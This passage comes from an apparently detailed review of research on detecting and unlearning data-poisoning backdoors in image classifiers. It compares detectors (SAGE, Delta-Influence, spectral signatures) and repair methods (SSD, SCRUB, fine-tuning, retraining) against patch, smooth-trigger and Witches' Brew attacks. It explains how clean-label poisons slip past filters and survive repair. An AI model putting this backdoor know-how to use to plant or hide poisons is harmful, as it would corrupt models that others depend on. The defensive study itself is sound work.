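| Poison rate in what is left | 0.10% | 0.86% |

Neither result would satisfy a developer. Spectral signatures removed nearly all the poisons but also more than two thirds of the clean data. Delta-Influence kept most of the data but lowered the poison rate only from 1% to 0.86%. Spectral signatures flagged 34,600 images and caught 1.4 times as many poisons as the roughly 346 expected in a random selection of that size. Delta-Influence flagged 2,900 images and caught 3.3 times as many as the roughly 29 expected by chance.

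The comparison flagged so many images that it must have used a much looser cut-off than the original rule of Tran and colleagues, who remove from each class one and a half times as many images as the defender expects poisons. If the defender expected 500 poisons, that rule would remove 750 images per class, or 7,500 in all. A stricter cut-off would have kept more clean images, but recall would presumably have been lower.

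Precision can matter less if the developer inspects the flagged images instead of deleting them. Checking 2,900 pictures by eye is feasible, and the false labels in BadNets would be obvious. With Witches' Brew, all 2,900 pictures would be correctly labelled, so the inspector would have little chance of picking out the 97 poisons.

### When the starting point is a training image

The *Delta-Influence* study also tried using a known poisoned training image in place of the affected test point, but the repair failed on CIFAR-10.

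A likely explanation follows from the influence formula. By the end of training, a large network fits nearly all its training images, so the gradient $g_*$ of a poisoned training image is small. In the two-class example, raising the probability of "1" from 0.9 to 0.999 on the starting picture makes every score a hundred times smaller. The network may also have memorised the picture from details unique to it, and then the images that most influence its answer may not be the ones with the trigger.

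In Witches' Brew, a poisoned image gives no error to trace. The model correctly classifies a poisoned frog as a frog, and thousands of clean frog images support that classification. The attack shows only on the affected test image, so a known poison cannot easily replace it.

A developer who starts out knowing some of the poisons, as in the formal definition of corrective unlearning, therefore needs a different kind of detector.

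### Detectors that learn from verified poisons

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, starts from known poisons. In the standard setup for CIFAR-10, the developer has two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images, two from each class. SAGE relies on the remaining poisons resembling the verified ones. It compares images in the feature space of a separate ResNet-18, which the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 so that the attacked data could not affect it.

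For each unverified image $i$, SAGE computes a weighted average of the verification results:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}.$$

The sums run over the verified images, with $g_j = 1$ for a poison and 0 for a clean image. $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and a larger $\tau$ gives the closest matches more weight. SAGE removes image $i$ if $\hat g_i \ge 0.5$. An image that resembles all 22 verified images equally scores $2/22$, or 9%. With $\tau = 13$, an image reaches the threshold if its similarity to the two poisons exceeds its similarity to the 20 clean images by $\ln(10)/13 \approx 0.18$. SAGE fits no parameters to the verified set, which would be far too small to train a classifier.

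Han and colleagues compared SAGE with three defences that do not use verified poisons. Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Meta-Sift ranks images by how clean they appear, and EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, with 500 poisons and pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

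| Detector | Poisons found | Images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 54% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 17% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 0.3% |

EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but found fewer poisons than the roughly 200 that random deletion would have removed. Deep k-NN does better against feature collision and its variants, because those poisons have the features of another class, so their neighbours come from that class. It found 219 of 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons in one setting, but never more than 56 of the gradient-matching poisons.

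The removal counts are better evidence of how well SAGE detects poisons than the attack's later success rate is. After Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, the success rate fell from 95% to 10%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Deleting 225 of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy by nearly five points. The models trained after cleaning may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way, which could also have weakened the attack.

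SAGE removed roughly eight to ten times as many clean images when the researchers drew its clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class. They did not test what happens if a poisoned image is wrongly verified as clean.

SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 13.1%, but the three attacks that select which images to stamp still had success rates between 27.2% and 46.2%. FLARE, a 2025 method that combines abnormal activations from all of a network's hidden layers, reduced the success rates of those three attacks to about 10% or less, but the models retrained on its filtered data were only 46% to 55% accurate on clean pictures.

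An attacker who knew about SAGE could make the poisons less alike, but they would probably be less effective. Han and colleagues identify such an attack as a threat to the method's main assumption but have not tested it.

*Checkerboard* (2026) shows a similar weakness in other recent detectors. It presents a clean-label backdoor and tests it on CIFAR-10 with only 20 poisons. PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector, scores each training image by how much it affects the most sensitive weights, and relies on poisons scoring clearly higher. But clean images' scores varied so widely, mostly from 0.4 to 0.95, that the 20 poisons did not stand out. Beatrix, which looks for a second cluster within the target class, had the same difficulty because the poisons overlapped with clean images.

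A third detector, FREAK, used 160 clean images for calibration. It caught 49.05% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 13.86% of the clean ones. At these rates, in a training set of 50,000 images with 20 poisons, it would flag about ten poisons and 6,900 clean images, a precision of 0.14%. The researchers chose these tests to show how well their own attack works, so the detectors may do better against other attacks. *SCR* (2026), one of the newest detectors, also relies on clean references, so a developer who uses it must first find images that are reliably clean.

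## How hard is each attack to unlearn?

Whether removing the poisons a developer has found repairs a model depends on the attack, on which poisons remain, and on whether the developer retrains the network or tries a repair that takes less computation. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, a developer could find 350 of 500 patch poisons and retrain from scratch without them, yet see no improvement. Li and colleagues found only 97 of 500 Witches' Brew poisons on CIFAR-10, but the attack stopped working once they retrained without the images they had flagged.

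### Retraining and four cheaper methods

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four methods that start from the poisoned weights. In their setup, the developer has the poisoned images identified so far and the rest of the training images, some of which are also poisoned.

- Retraining starts from new random weights and uses only the remaining images.
- Catastrophic forgetting (CF) is ordinary fine-tuning. The developer goes on training the poisoned network on the remaining images, in the hope that it will lose what it learned from the deleted ones.
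- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no training. It shrinks the weights that matter far more for the known poisons than for the remaining images.
- SCRUB alternates between two kinds of training step. One moves the network's answers on the known poisons away from the original model's answers. The other trains it on the remaining images and keeps its answers there close to the original's.
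- BadT, short for "bad teacher", trains the network to imitate an untrained random network on the known poisons and the original model on everything else.

The original CIFAR-10 models trained for 4,000 steps, and CF, SCRUB and BadT each ran for another 1,000. The table gives the average running times and the change in accuracy on pictures the manipulation does not affect. The accuracy figures are CIFAR-10 averages over different values of $\alpha$, the share of the manipulated set that the developer has found.

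| Method | Minutes | Change after a patch attack (points) | Change after Interclass Confusion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 49.9 | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| CF | 10.5 | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| SSD | 1.8 | −8.94 | −1.63 |
| SCRUB | 16.9 | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| BadT | 33.2 | +0.29 | +0.23 |

Four of the five methods kept or slightly improved clean accuracy after the patch attack. A method that did nothing would score zero in this column, so the table is weak evidence of whether the repair worked. To measure the repair itself, Goel and colleagues used corrected accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures with the trigger or from the two confused classes.

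### Patch poisons when only some are known

On this measure, CF and SCRUB did no better against the patch attack than retraining, which helps only once the developer has found about 80% of the poisons. SCRUB did slightly better than CF. BadT failed on both manipulations because it makes the model answer randomly on the known poisons instead of correctly.

SCRUB and BadT have a further weakness when $\alpha$ is small. Both train the network to preserve the original model's predictions on the remaining images. If 400 of those images are stamped trucks that the original model classifies as airplanes, this trains the network to keep classifying them as airplanes.

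With Interclass Confusion, by contrast, retraining helped steadily more as $\alpha$ grew, and CF did better than SCRUB. Simple counting explains much of the difference between the two attacks. Suppose that in CIFAR-10, either 500 images have a white patch and the label "airplane", or 2,500 of the 5,000 cat images are labelled "dog". The developer finds and deletes a share $\alpha$ of the manipulated images.

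| Share found ($\alpha$) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with the patch still in the data | 500 | 400 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Share of these labelled "airplane" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | none left |
| Cats still in the data | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,750 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of these labelled "dog" | 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

Each deletion of a mislabelled cat raises the share of the remaining cats that are labelled "cat", so a new network is more likely to learn the correct label. Deleting patch poisons, however, leaves the rule that a patch means "airplane" perfectly accurate on the training data until the last stamped picture is gone. The rule fails earlier only if too few stamped pictures remain for the network to learn it.

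The number of classes also matters. Goel and colleagues repeated the patch attack on PCam, a medical dataset with two classes, tissue images with a tumour and tissue images without one. This time, SCRUB greatly improved the model even when the developer knew few of the poisons. When there are only two classes, moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one, but a ten-class network that stops labelling a stamped truck as an airplane could still give it any of eight other wrong labels.

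### Why SSD removes a patch but not a class confusion

SSD restored corrected accuracy on the patch attack with only 10% of the poisons known. To decide which weights to shrink, it measures how sensitive the loss is to each of them. Let $g_{ij}$ be the slope of the loss on image $i$ with respect to weight $j$, and let $R = S_{tr} \setminus S_f$ be the remaining images. The relative importance of the weight is

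$$r_j = \frac{\frac{1}{|S_f|}\sum_{i \in S_f} g_{ij}^2}{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} g_{ij}^2}.$$

If $r_j$ exceeds a threshold, SSD multiplies the weight by $c/r_j$, where the developer chooses the constant $c$. With a threshold of 100 and $c = 10$, a weight with a ratio of 800 shrinks to an eightieth of its size, and a weight with a ratio of 60 does not change.

In the linear digit classifier used earlier, the corner under the patch is black in every clean picture, so clean pictures have no slope at the patch weights. If the developer knows 50 of the 500 poisons, the other 450 remain among 49,500 clean pictures. At those weights, the average squared slope over the remaining images is $450/49{,}950$ of the average over the poisons, so the patch weights have a ratio of about 111. The unknown poisons weaken the signal, but it is still easy to see. SSD never trains on the remaining images, so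 the 450 poisons among them cannot restore the backdoor.

Goel and colleagues proposed that real networks behave similarly, with a few weights linking the patch to the false label, whereas Interclass Confusion spreads its effect over many. Their histogram supports this, as the ratios reach about 800 for the patch but stay below 200 for the swapped labels. A network needs the same weights to recognise correctly labelled cats and mislabelled ones, so shrinking those weights would damage both. SSD did not improve on the original model for Interclass Confusion at any value of $\alpha$.

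The evidence for the patch is fairly strong, because SSD changes the suspected weights directly and the backdoor disappeared when it did. The histogram for the confused classes only shows that no weight stands out by this measure. The measure may also overstate how much the patch's weights stand out when $\alpha$ is small. In the linear example, the ratio could reach 800 only if the developer knew nearly nine tenths of the poisons.

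SSD reduced clean accuracy from 90.52% to about 81.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 73.79% to about 70.5% on CIFAR-100. Part of the loss may come from the way the settings were chosen. A real developer can't measure corrected accuracy without knowing the correct labels and the affected domain, so Goel and colleagues ranked settings by the average of accuracy on ordinary validation pictures and the share of known poisons whose classification had changed. This average can favour a setting that changes the last few poisons' classifications but loses a lot of accuracy. For example, a setting that changes the classification of every known poison and leaves the model 81.6% accurate scores 90.8, while one that changes 80% of them and keeps accuracy at 90.5% scores only about 85.3.

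Goel and colleagues found that some settings achieved both aims, but few of the settings with the highest clean accuracy did. They tried 50 combinations of threshold and constant. At 1.8 minutes each, these would take 90 minutes, which is longer than retraining once. A developer could save time by computing the slopes only once.

A successful repair can also help find the remaining poisons. After SSD, the network classified most of the poisoned training pictures by what they really showed, so a developer could compare its answers with the labels and look for stamped pictures where the two differ.

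### When the developer knows every poison

In the January 2026 revision of *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues avoided the problem of partial knowledge by giving each unlearning method the complete list of poisons. They then tested whether the method could match a model retrained without them. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and gave each method budgets of 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of that computation, the largest being about ten epochs.

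They tested eight methods, including SCRUB and SSD. Gradient descent (GD) fine-tunes the model on the remaining images, the same basic idea as CF, and another method does the same but adds random noise to each step. Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the training updates for the deleted images, and NegGrad+ combines ascent on those images with descent on the rest. CFk and EUk change only the final layers. CFk continues training them, and EUk retrains them from random weights.

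None of the eight unlearning methods removed Witches' Brew when the attacker had poisoned 750 images, or 1.5% of the training set. Gradient descent usually kept the model accurate but left the attacker's target image misclassified. Pawelczyk and colleagues write in the text that gradient ascent alleviates targeted poisoning on ResNet-18, but in the caption to the results they write that no method removes the poisons. Both statements can be true if gradient ascent lowered the poison success rate, but not to that of a retrained model.

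Gradient ascent is also poorly suited to unlearning Witches' Brew. It makes the network less sure of a poisoned picture's label, which is useful against BadNets because those labels are false. Witches' Brew poisons are labelled correctly, so ascent on a poisoned picture of a frog makes the network worse at recognising frogs.

Gaussian poisons, whose random noise shows whether a model still depends on particular training images, gave the same result. All eight methods left a detectable trace of the noise. Most of them did well on a standard membership test, so an auditor who relied on that test alone would have passed methods that had not removed the images' influence.

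General damage was much easier to repair. Pawelczyk and colleagues caused it with Gradient Canceling, which chooses poisons so that training settles at bad weights. The table gives test accuracy after ten epochs of repair.

| Poisoned images | Before repair | GD | SCRUB | CFk | EUk | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% | 85.48% | 71.20% | 49.90% | 89.24% |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% | 85.45% | 72.69% | 50.65% | 89.24% |
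| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% | 84.15% | 63.80% | 43.26% | 89.24% |

With 1,250 poisons, GD recovered 87% of the lost accuracy and SCRUB 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but their own numbers do not support this. The two methods that changed only the final layers made the model less accurate. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing.

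The last column is the strongest evidence against the methods meant to use less compute than full retraining, because retraining for the same ten epochs gave the highest figure in every row. Retraining also did better with the smallest budget, reaching 87.04% after two epochs, compared with at most 84.34% for GD. By these figures, a developer who knew all the poisons would have done better to retrain from scratch and stop early.

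*MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning methods, also assumes that the developer knows all the poisons. Its tests on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18 with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels, or with 5,000 backdoor poisons. On flipped labels, a method that pushes many weights to zero gave the best balance between forgetting and accuracy. Another method, PGU, kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 images but not 5,000. Results varied so much with the attack and its settings that a method's success against one kind of poison was a poor predictor of its success against another.

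### Why fine-tuning can leave the attack in place

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. Poisons may move the weights further than ordinary images do, so a short repair would end before reversing the change. They may also move the weights in directions that clean images hardly affect, in which case even a long repair on clean images would not undo it.

To test the first idea, the researchers fixed the features of a ResNet-18 and trained only a logistic regression on top of them. This model has a single best solution for any dataset, so they could measure how far the solution moved when they removed the poisons. It moved much farther than when they removed random clean images. A whole ResNet-18 has no single best solution, and two training runs can end far apart just because they started from different random weights.

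They tested the second idea with linear regression. They chose a set of clean images whose removal would require as large a change in the weights as removing the poisons, so the size of the change could not explain any difference. Then they compared the direction of a gradient step on clean data with the direction of the required change. For the poisons, the two were nearly perpendicular.

The linear digit classifier is an extreme case. Fine-tuning on its clean pictures produces no gradient at the patch weights, so only weight decay reduces them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, 1,000 steps multiply these weights by $(1 - 0.00005)^{1000} \approx 0.95$. If the patch added 8 to the lead of the attacker's class, it still adds about 7.6, enough to overcome the lead of 6 in the earlier example. Retraining from scratch works because the patch weights start near zero and no picture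 increases them.

Both explanations remain conjectures for deep networks, and the second does not fit the results for Gradient Canceling, where fine-tuning on clean images repaired most of the damage. This is probably because, once the developer deletes the poisons, nothing cancels the clean images' gradient, and fine-tuning moves the network back towards good weights. Witches' Brew makes the network misclassify one suitcase or one airplane outside the training set. That error hardly raises the loss on any clean image, so the clean images produce no comparable gradient to correct it.

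### Retraining without the flagged images

Li and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 without the images that Delta-Influence had flagged. They counted a repair as successful if the poison success rate fell below 5%. Delta-Influence met this standard for all three attacks on both CIFAR datasets. The next best detectors, activation clustering and the influence estimate EK-FAC, each met it in three of the six cases.

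The table shows how many poisons stayed in the training set in these six successful repairs. The counts are calculated from the detection rates and precision that Li and colleagues report.

| Attack and dataset | Poisons deleted | Poisons left | Clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0 | about 3,260 |
| Smooth trigger, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 0 | about 4,190 |
| Patch trigger, CIFAR-10 | about 495 | about 5 | about 2,320 |
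| Patch trigger, CIFAR-100 | about 339 | about 11 | about 570 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 403 | about 2,840 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 78 | 47 | about 3,640 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the smooth trigger is the hardest of the three to unlearn, because the model recovers only if the developer removes nearly all the poisons. They compared detectors that missed different numbers of poisons, but each detector also deleted a different set of clean images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the remaining poisons. A direct test would delete random shares of the smooth-trigger poisons, as Goel and colleagues did with the patch, and find the share at which the backdoor disappears.

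The smooth pattern's backdoor may be hard to unlearn, because the pattern misleads even an unpoisoned network and can have as large an effect as a few bright pixels, despite being faint. In the linear example, a trigger's effect grows with the number of pixels it changes times the square of the change in brightness. Nine white pixels in a black corner give $9 \times 1^2 = 9$, and a pattern that changes each of 1,024 pixels by a tenth of the range gives $1{,}024 \times 0.1^2 \approx 10$. This calculation ignores the clean images, which affect the weights under a smooth pattern much more than those in a black corner.

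Li and colleagues also tried CF, SSD, SCRUB and BadT on the images that Delta-Influence had flagged. CF removed the attacks about as well as retraining did, with less computation and little loss of accuracy. SSD and SCRUB removed them too but made the models less accurate, and BadT failed again. SCRUB reduced accuracy because it also acted on clean images that had been flagged. With the smooth trigger on CIFAR-10, about 3,260 of the roughly 3,760 flagged images were clean, and SCRUB moved the model away from its correct answers on all of them, whereas retraining and CF only left them out of training.

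When SCRUB used the lists from activation clustering, spectral signatures and EK-FAC, it damaged the models so badly that they performed like untrained networks. Their poison success rates were low only because they could no longer classify anything.

Wrongly flagged images matter more in a smaller dataset. On Imagenette, with a patch trigger, Li and colleagues brought the poison success rate below 1% with both Delta-Influence and EK-FAC. The model was 79.7% accurate after Delta-Influence but only 68.7% accurate after EK-FAC. About half of the images Delta-Influence flagged were clean, compared with nearly four fifths of those EK-FAC flagged. Starting from ten misclassified images instead of one raised the accuracy after EK-FAC to 75.8%.

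### Is the patch easy or hard to remove?

Li and colleagues call the patch trigger relatively easy to unlearn, while Goel and colleagues use it to show that retraining can fail. Their results conflict less than these descriptions suggest. When Goel and colleagues deleted a random share of 500 poisons, the backdoor survived as long as more than about 100 were left, whereas Delta-Influence left about five.

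The other five detectors that Li and colleagues ran on the same attack missed between about 25 and 165 patch poisons on CIFAR-10. The more poisons a detector found, the lower the poison success rate tended to be after retraining. Both studies therefore fit a simple account in which a network learns the patch if enough stamped pictures remain and ignores it otherwise. On this account, unlearning the patch would be easy for a developer who finds 95% of the poisons but hopeless for one who finds half.

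Another possible explanation is that detectors find the most harmful poisons first, so deleting the 70% they find weakens the attack more than deleting a random 70%. Neither study tests this for the patch, which would require deleting equal numbers of detected and random poisons. This explanation seems less likely for the patch than for other attacks, because all the poisons carry the same patch and false label and should be nearly interchangeable. The studies also used different patches and networks, which may change how many poisons a backdoor needs.

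### What the small detected share of Witches' Brew did

On CIFAR-10, the Witches' Brew attack failed even though 403 of its 500 poisons stayed in the data, which interchangeable poisons cannot explain. To examine this result, Li and colleagues put back the poisons that Delta-Influence had found, deleted all the others, and trained again. They did the same on CIFAR-100. The table also includes their runs of Delta-Influence that started from a known poison instead of the misclassified test image.

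| What they deleted | Poisons left | Poison success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | |
| Images flagged from the test picture | 403 | 0% | 91.0% |
| All poisons that Delta-Influence had missed | 97 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Images flagged from a known poison | 458 | 100% | 90.3% |
| *CIFAR-100* | | | |
| Images flagged from the test picture | 47 | 0% | 71.9% |
| All poisons that Delta-Influence had missed | 78 | 100% | 72.8% |
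| Images flagged from a known poison | 20 | 0% | 71.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisons make the attack succeed and that Delta-Influence finds them. The second row directly supports half of this claim, because the 97 detected poisons, less than 0.2% of the training set, were enough to make the model misclassify the chosen picture without the other 403.

Those 97 may not be special, since a random 97 of the 500 might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues did not test a random set, but Xu and colleagues attacked hundreds of CIFAR-10 pictures and found that even 50 poisons often succeed, depending on the picture.

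The other half of the claim, that the 403 missed poisons are harmless, rests on an uneven comparison. In the first row, the researchers deleted 97 poisons and about 2,840 clean images, which Delta-Influence picked because they also seemed to influence the wrong answer. In the second row, they deleted only poisons, which is why clean accuracy is higher. Many of the deleted clean images may have been ordinary pictures of the attacker's target class, and a network trained on fewer of those may be less likely to predict that class.

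The third row makes this alternative somewhat less likely. Clean accuracy fell further than in the first row, which suggests that the researchers deleted at least as many useful clean images. The attack still succeeded, but they had chosen those images for their influence on a training picture. Deleting only the 97 poisons, and then only the 2,840 clean images, would settle the question.

The design of Witches' Brew suggests another explanation. If Delta-Influence finds the poisons that contribute most to the combined gradient, the combined gradient of the other 403 may be weak or point in the wrong direction. Nobody has measured the gradients of the two groups to check this. The percentages are also averages over three random seeds, and since each attack targets one picture, 0% and 100% may each describe as few as three models.

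### Is Witches' Brew hard to unlearn?

Pawelczyk and colleagues could not remove this attack even with the full list of poisons, while Li and colleagues removed it with a fifth of them. Much of the conflict arises because they used different methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight approximate methods that need less computation than retraining, and none worked as well as retraining without the poisons, which they used as their standard. Li and colleagues obtained their main results by retraining.

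The results for CF and GD are harder to reconcile, because both names refer to the same method, which is to train the whole network further on the remaining images. Li and colleagues report that CF removes poisons nearly as well as retraining, but Pawelczyk and colleagues report that GD does not remove Witches' Brew.

A larger computing budget explains less of the difference than it seems to. Li and colleagues followed the procedure of Goel and colleagues and ran CF for 1,000 steps on batches of 512 images. That is about ten passes through CIFAR-10, the same as the ten epochs that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed. Relative to the original training, though, Li and colleagues ran CF for longer, at a quarter of 4,000 steps compared with a tenth of 100 epochs. The poisons' effect may be harder to remove from a network that has trained on them for 100 epochs than from one that has trained on them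 for about 41.

The learning rate may matter more than the number of passes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned with the original training settings, including a learning rate above 0.0025. In their tests on general damage, Pawelczyk and colleagues searched for the best rate between 0.000001 and 0.00005. If they used similar rates against Witches' Brew, with the same kind of optimiser as Goel and colleagues, each step moved the weights at most a fiftieth as far, and the weights could not have moved the long distance described in their first explanation.

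The attacks also differed in size, as Pawelczyk and colleagues used 750 poisons and Li and colleagues used 500. The CF runs also left out thousands of clean images that seemed to support the wrong answer, while GD trained on every clean image. To find out which of these differences matters, a researcher could take one poisoned model, delete exactly the known poisons, and fine-tune it at several learning rates.

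## Why test on these three attacks, and what do they leave untested?

A model that withstands one attack may be vulnerable to another. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, a random forest lost less than a point of accuracy to random label flipping, while two linear models lost several. But when they stamped a white square on handwritten digits, the forest was the most vulnerable of the three models, classifying every stamped test digit as a zero at all three poison rates. The success of repair methods also depends on the attack. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed the patch backdoor but did nothing to correct the effect of swapped labels. A test bed therefore needs several attacks that differ in ways that matter for repair.

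### What the three attacks contrast

Li and colleagues chose the patch trigger, the smooth trigger and Witches' Brew for broad coverage. The table compares the three.

| | Patch trigger (BadNets) | Smooth trigger | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extent of the pattern | A few pixels in one corner | Whole image | Whole image |
| Trigger on the test image? | Yes | Yes | No |
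| Same pattern in training and test? | Yes | Yes | No; each poison has its own, and the test image has none |
| Affected test images | Many | Many | One |

Each attack defeats some shortcut that works on another. Searching for a small, sharp-edged square can find the patch but not the smooth trigger. Checking labels exposes both backdoors but not Witches' Brew. With a backdoor, the developer can also combine evidence from several misread pictures, whereas Witches' Brew causes only one picture to be misread.

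The two backdoors differ only in the pattern row, so if a method removes the patch but not the smooth trigger, the pattern is the most likely reason. Witches' Brew differs from the patch in all five rows, so if a method handles those two differently, we can't tell from these three attacks which difference is responsible.

The three attacks don't include a backdoor with correct labels, which would help to separate the explanations. Alex and colleagues tested one that adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of a single class and leaves their labels alone. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded only 18.9% of the time without a defence, but six of seven defences failed to reduce that rate. On German traffic signs it succeeded 57% of the time, and only spectral signatures brought the rate below 45%. Some of the small differences may be chance variation between training runs. Still, a method that removed all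 three attacks could fail on this one.

Li and colleagues also chose each attack because of its reported effects in earlier work. Goel and colleagues had used the patch to show that retraining can fail, and Pawelczyk and colleagues had found Witches' Brew hard to unlearn. For the smooth trigger, Li and colleagues cite Alex and colleagues, who used a different frequency attack, so the evidence that the smooth trigger is hard to unlearn comes mainly from the new experiments.

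### How often the three appear together

Two more papers help show what researchers usually test. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduces a shared benchmark for poisoning attacks. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) presents an improved version of SSD for removing backdoors when the developer knows only some of the poisons.

| Work | Purpose | Attacks tested |
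|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Comparing attacks | Witches' Brew, feature collision and two variants, two clean-label backdoors |
| Goel and colleagues | Unlearning | Patch trigger, Interclass Confusion |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Unlearning | Witches' Brew, Gradient Canceling, Gaussian poisons |
| Schoepf and colleagues | Unlearning | Patch trigger, patch in a random corner, sine waves over the whole image |
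| Alex and colleagues | Detection | Patch trigger and six other backdoors |
| Li and colleagues | Detection and unlearning | Patch trigger, smooth trigger, Witches' Brew |
| *MUBox* | Unlearning | Label flipping, a backdoor |
| Han and colleagues | Detection | Gradient matching (the method behind Witches' Brew), two feature-collision attacks, four clean-label backdoors |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Comparing attacks | Patch trigger, label flipping |

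These three attacks are not a standard test set. Only Li and colleagues use all three, and none of the other eight works combines two of them. The patch trigger appears in at least five of the nine works, Witches' Brew in four, and the smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues in only one. Nine works are a small, unsystematic sample, so the exact counts matter less than the lack of overlap.

Much unlearning research does not involve poisoning. According to *MUBox*, earlier evaluations mostly had a model forget randomly chosen images or a whole class, which it describes as the simplest cases.

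Without a shared set of attacks, it is hard to know how far a good result generalises. Schoepf and colleagues estimate each weight's importance with a method that produces fewer extreme values than SSD's. They then shrink the suspicious weights until the model gives the known poisons their false labels only about a fifth as often as before. They tested this on the patch attack from Goel and colleagues, varying the number of poisons and the share of them that was known. The repair score is the model's accuracy on triggered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poisons.

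| Method | Repair score | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Repair score with one known poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poisons | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.68 | 18.2% |
| Improved SSD | 93.7% | −1.41 | 68.0% |

This is a large improvement, especially when the developer has found only one poisoned image. But the method still depends on a few weights standing out, which happens with the patch but not with Interclass Confusion. Moving the patch to a random corner and adding sine waves broaden the test, but both are still triggers. The experiments do not show whether the method can undo swapped labels or Witches' Brew.

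### How test settings change the results

How hard an attack is to stop also depends on the dataset, the network and how the victim trains it. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four clean-label attacks in settings close to the original papers, then changed one setting at a time and averaged each result over 100 trials. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but only 51% when the victim trained on randomly flipped and cropped images. Convex Polytope, a variant that surrounds the chosen picture with poisons in feature space, dropped from 88% to 19%. A hidden-trigger backdoor dropped from 69% to as low as 18% when a ResNet-18 replaced the original, less widely used network.

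Mirroring the attacked picture reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7%, so an attacker who does not know exactly which photograph the system will receive may fail. The success of backdoors depended strongly on the size of the patch.

Poison rates are not comparable across datasets. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent trend. Readers can therefore learn little about an attack's strength from the poison rate alone.

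In their benchmark, each attack may alter 500 CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 brightness levels, and the researchers average the results over three network designs trained from scratch. Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time, and none of the other five attacks exceeded 3%. That is a good reason to use it as the clean-label attack in a test of repair, since testing against an attack that rarely works shows little about the repair. But 26% is far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported with a bound of 16 and a single network design.

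The ranking was different on TinyImageNet, where Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32%. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the gap is 11 successes against 8 and could easily be chance.

The table gives clearer evidence that changing the dataset can reverse which backdoor is harder to stop. It lists poison success rates from Alex and colleagues, who tested each attack separately and retrained the model after each defence had filtered the data.

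| Defence | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Frequency attack, CIFAR-10 | Patch, German signs | Frequency attack, German signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 100.0% | 90.4% | 99.7% |
| Activation clustering | 86.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 98.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 88.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 100.0% |

On CIFAR-10, both defences stopped the frequency attack and left the patch almost untouched. On the German signs, the same two defences did the opposite. The researchers tuned every defence on CIFAR-10 and applied it to the signs unchanged, which may explain part of the reversal. The signs also fall into 43 classes of unequal size. This frequency attack is not the smooth trigger, but the results suggest that "the patch is easy and the smooth trigger is hard" may not hold on every dataset.

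### Imagenette

Li and colleagues repeated their experiments on Imagenette to see whether their conclusions hold for larger images. They also enlarged the patch from 3×3 to 22×22 pixels, used a larger smooth pattern, and raised the Witches' Brew bound on pixel changes from 16 to 32.

If the images are 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for a ResNet-18, the larger patch covers about 1% of each image, close to the 0.9% covered on CIFAR. The looser bound makes Witches' Brew stronger in absolute terms, because it lets the attacker change each colour value by up to an eighth of its range, but it also makes the changes easier to see.

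The main text gives the poison rate as 10%, but the counts in the appendix match that figure for only one attack. The percentages below assume the current version of Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger | 858 | 9.1% |
| Smooth trigger | 300 | 3.2% |
| Witches' Brew | 947 | 10.0% |

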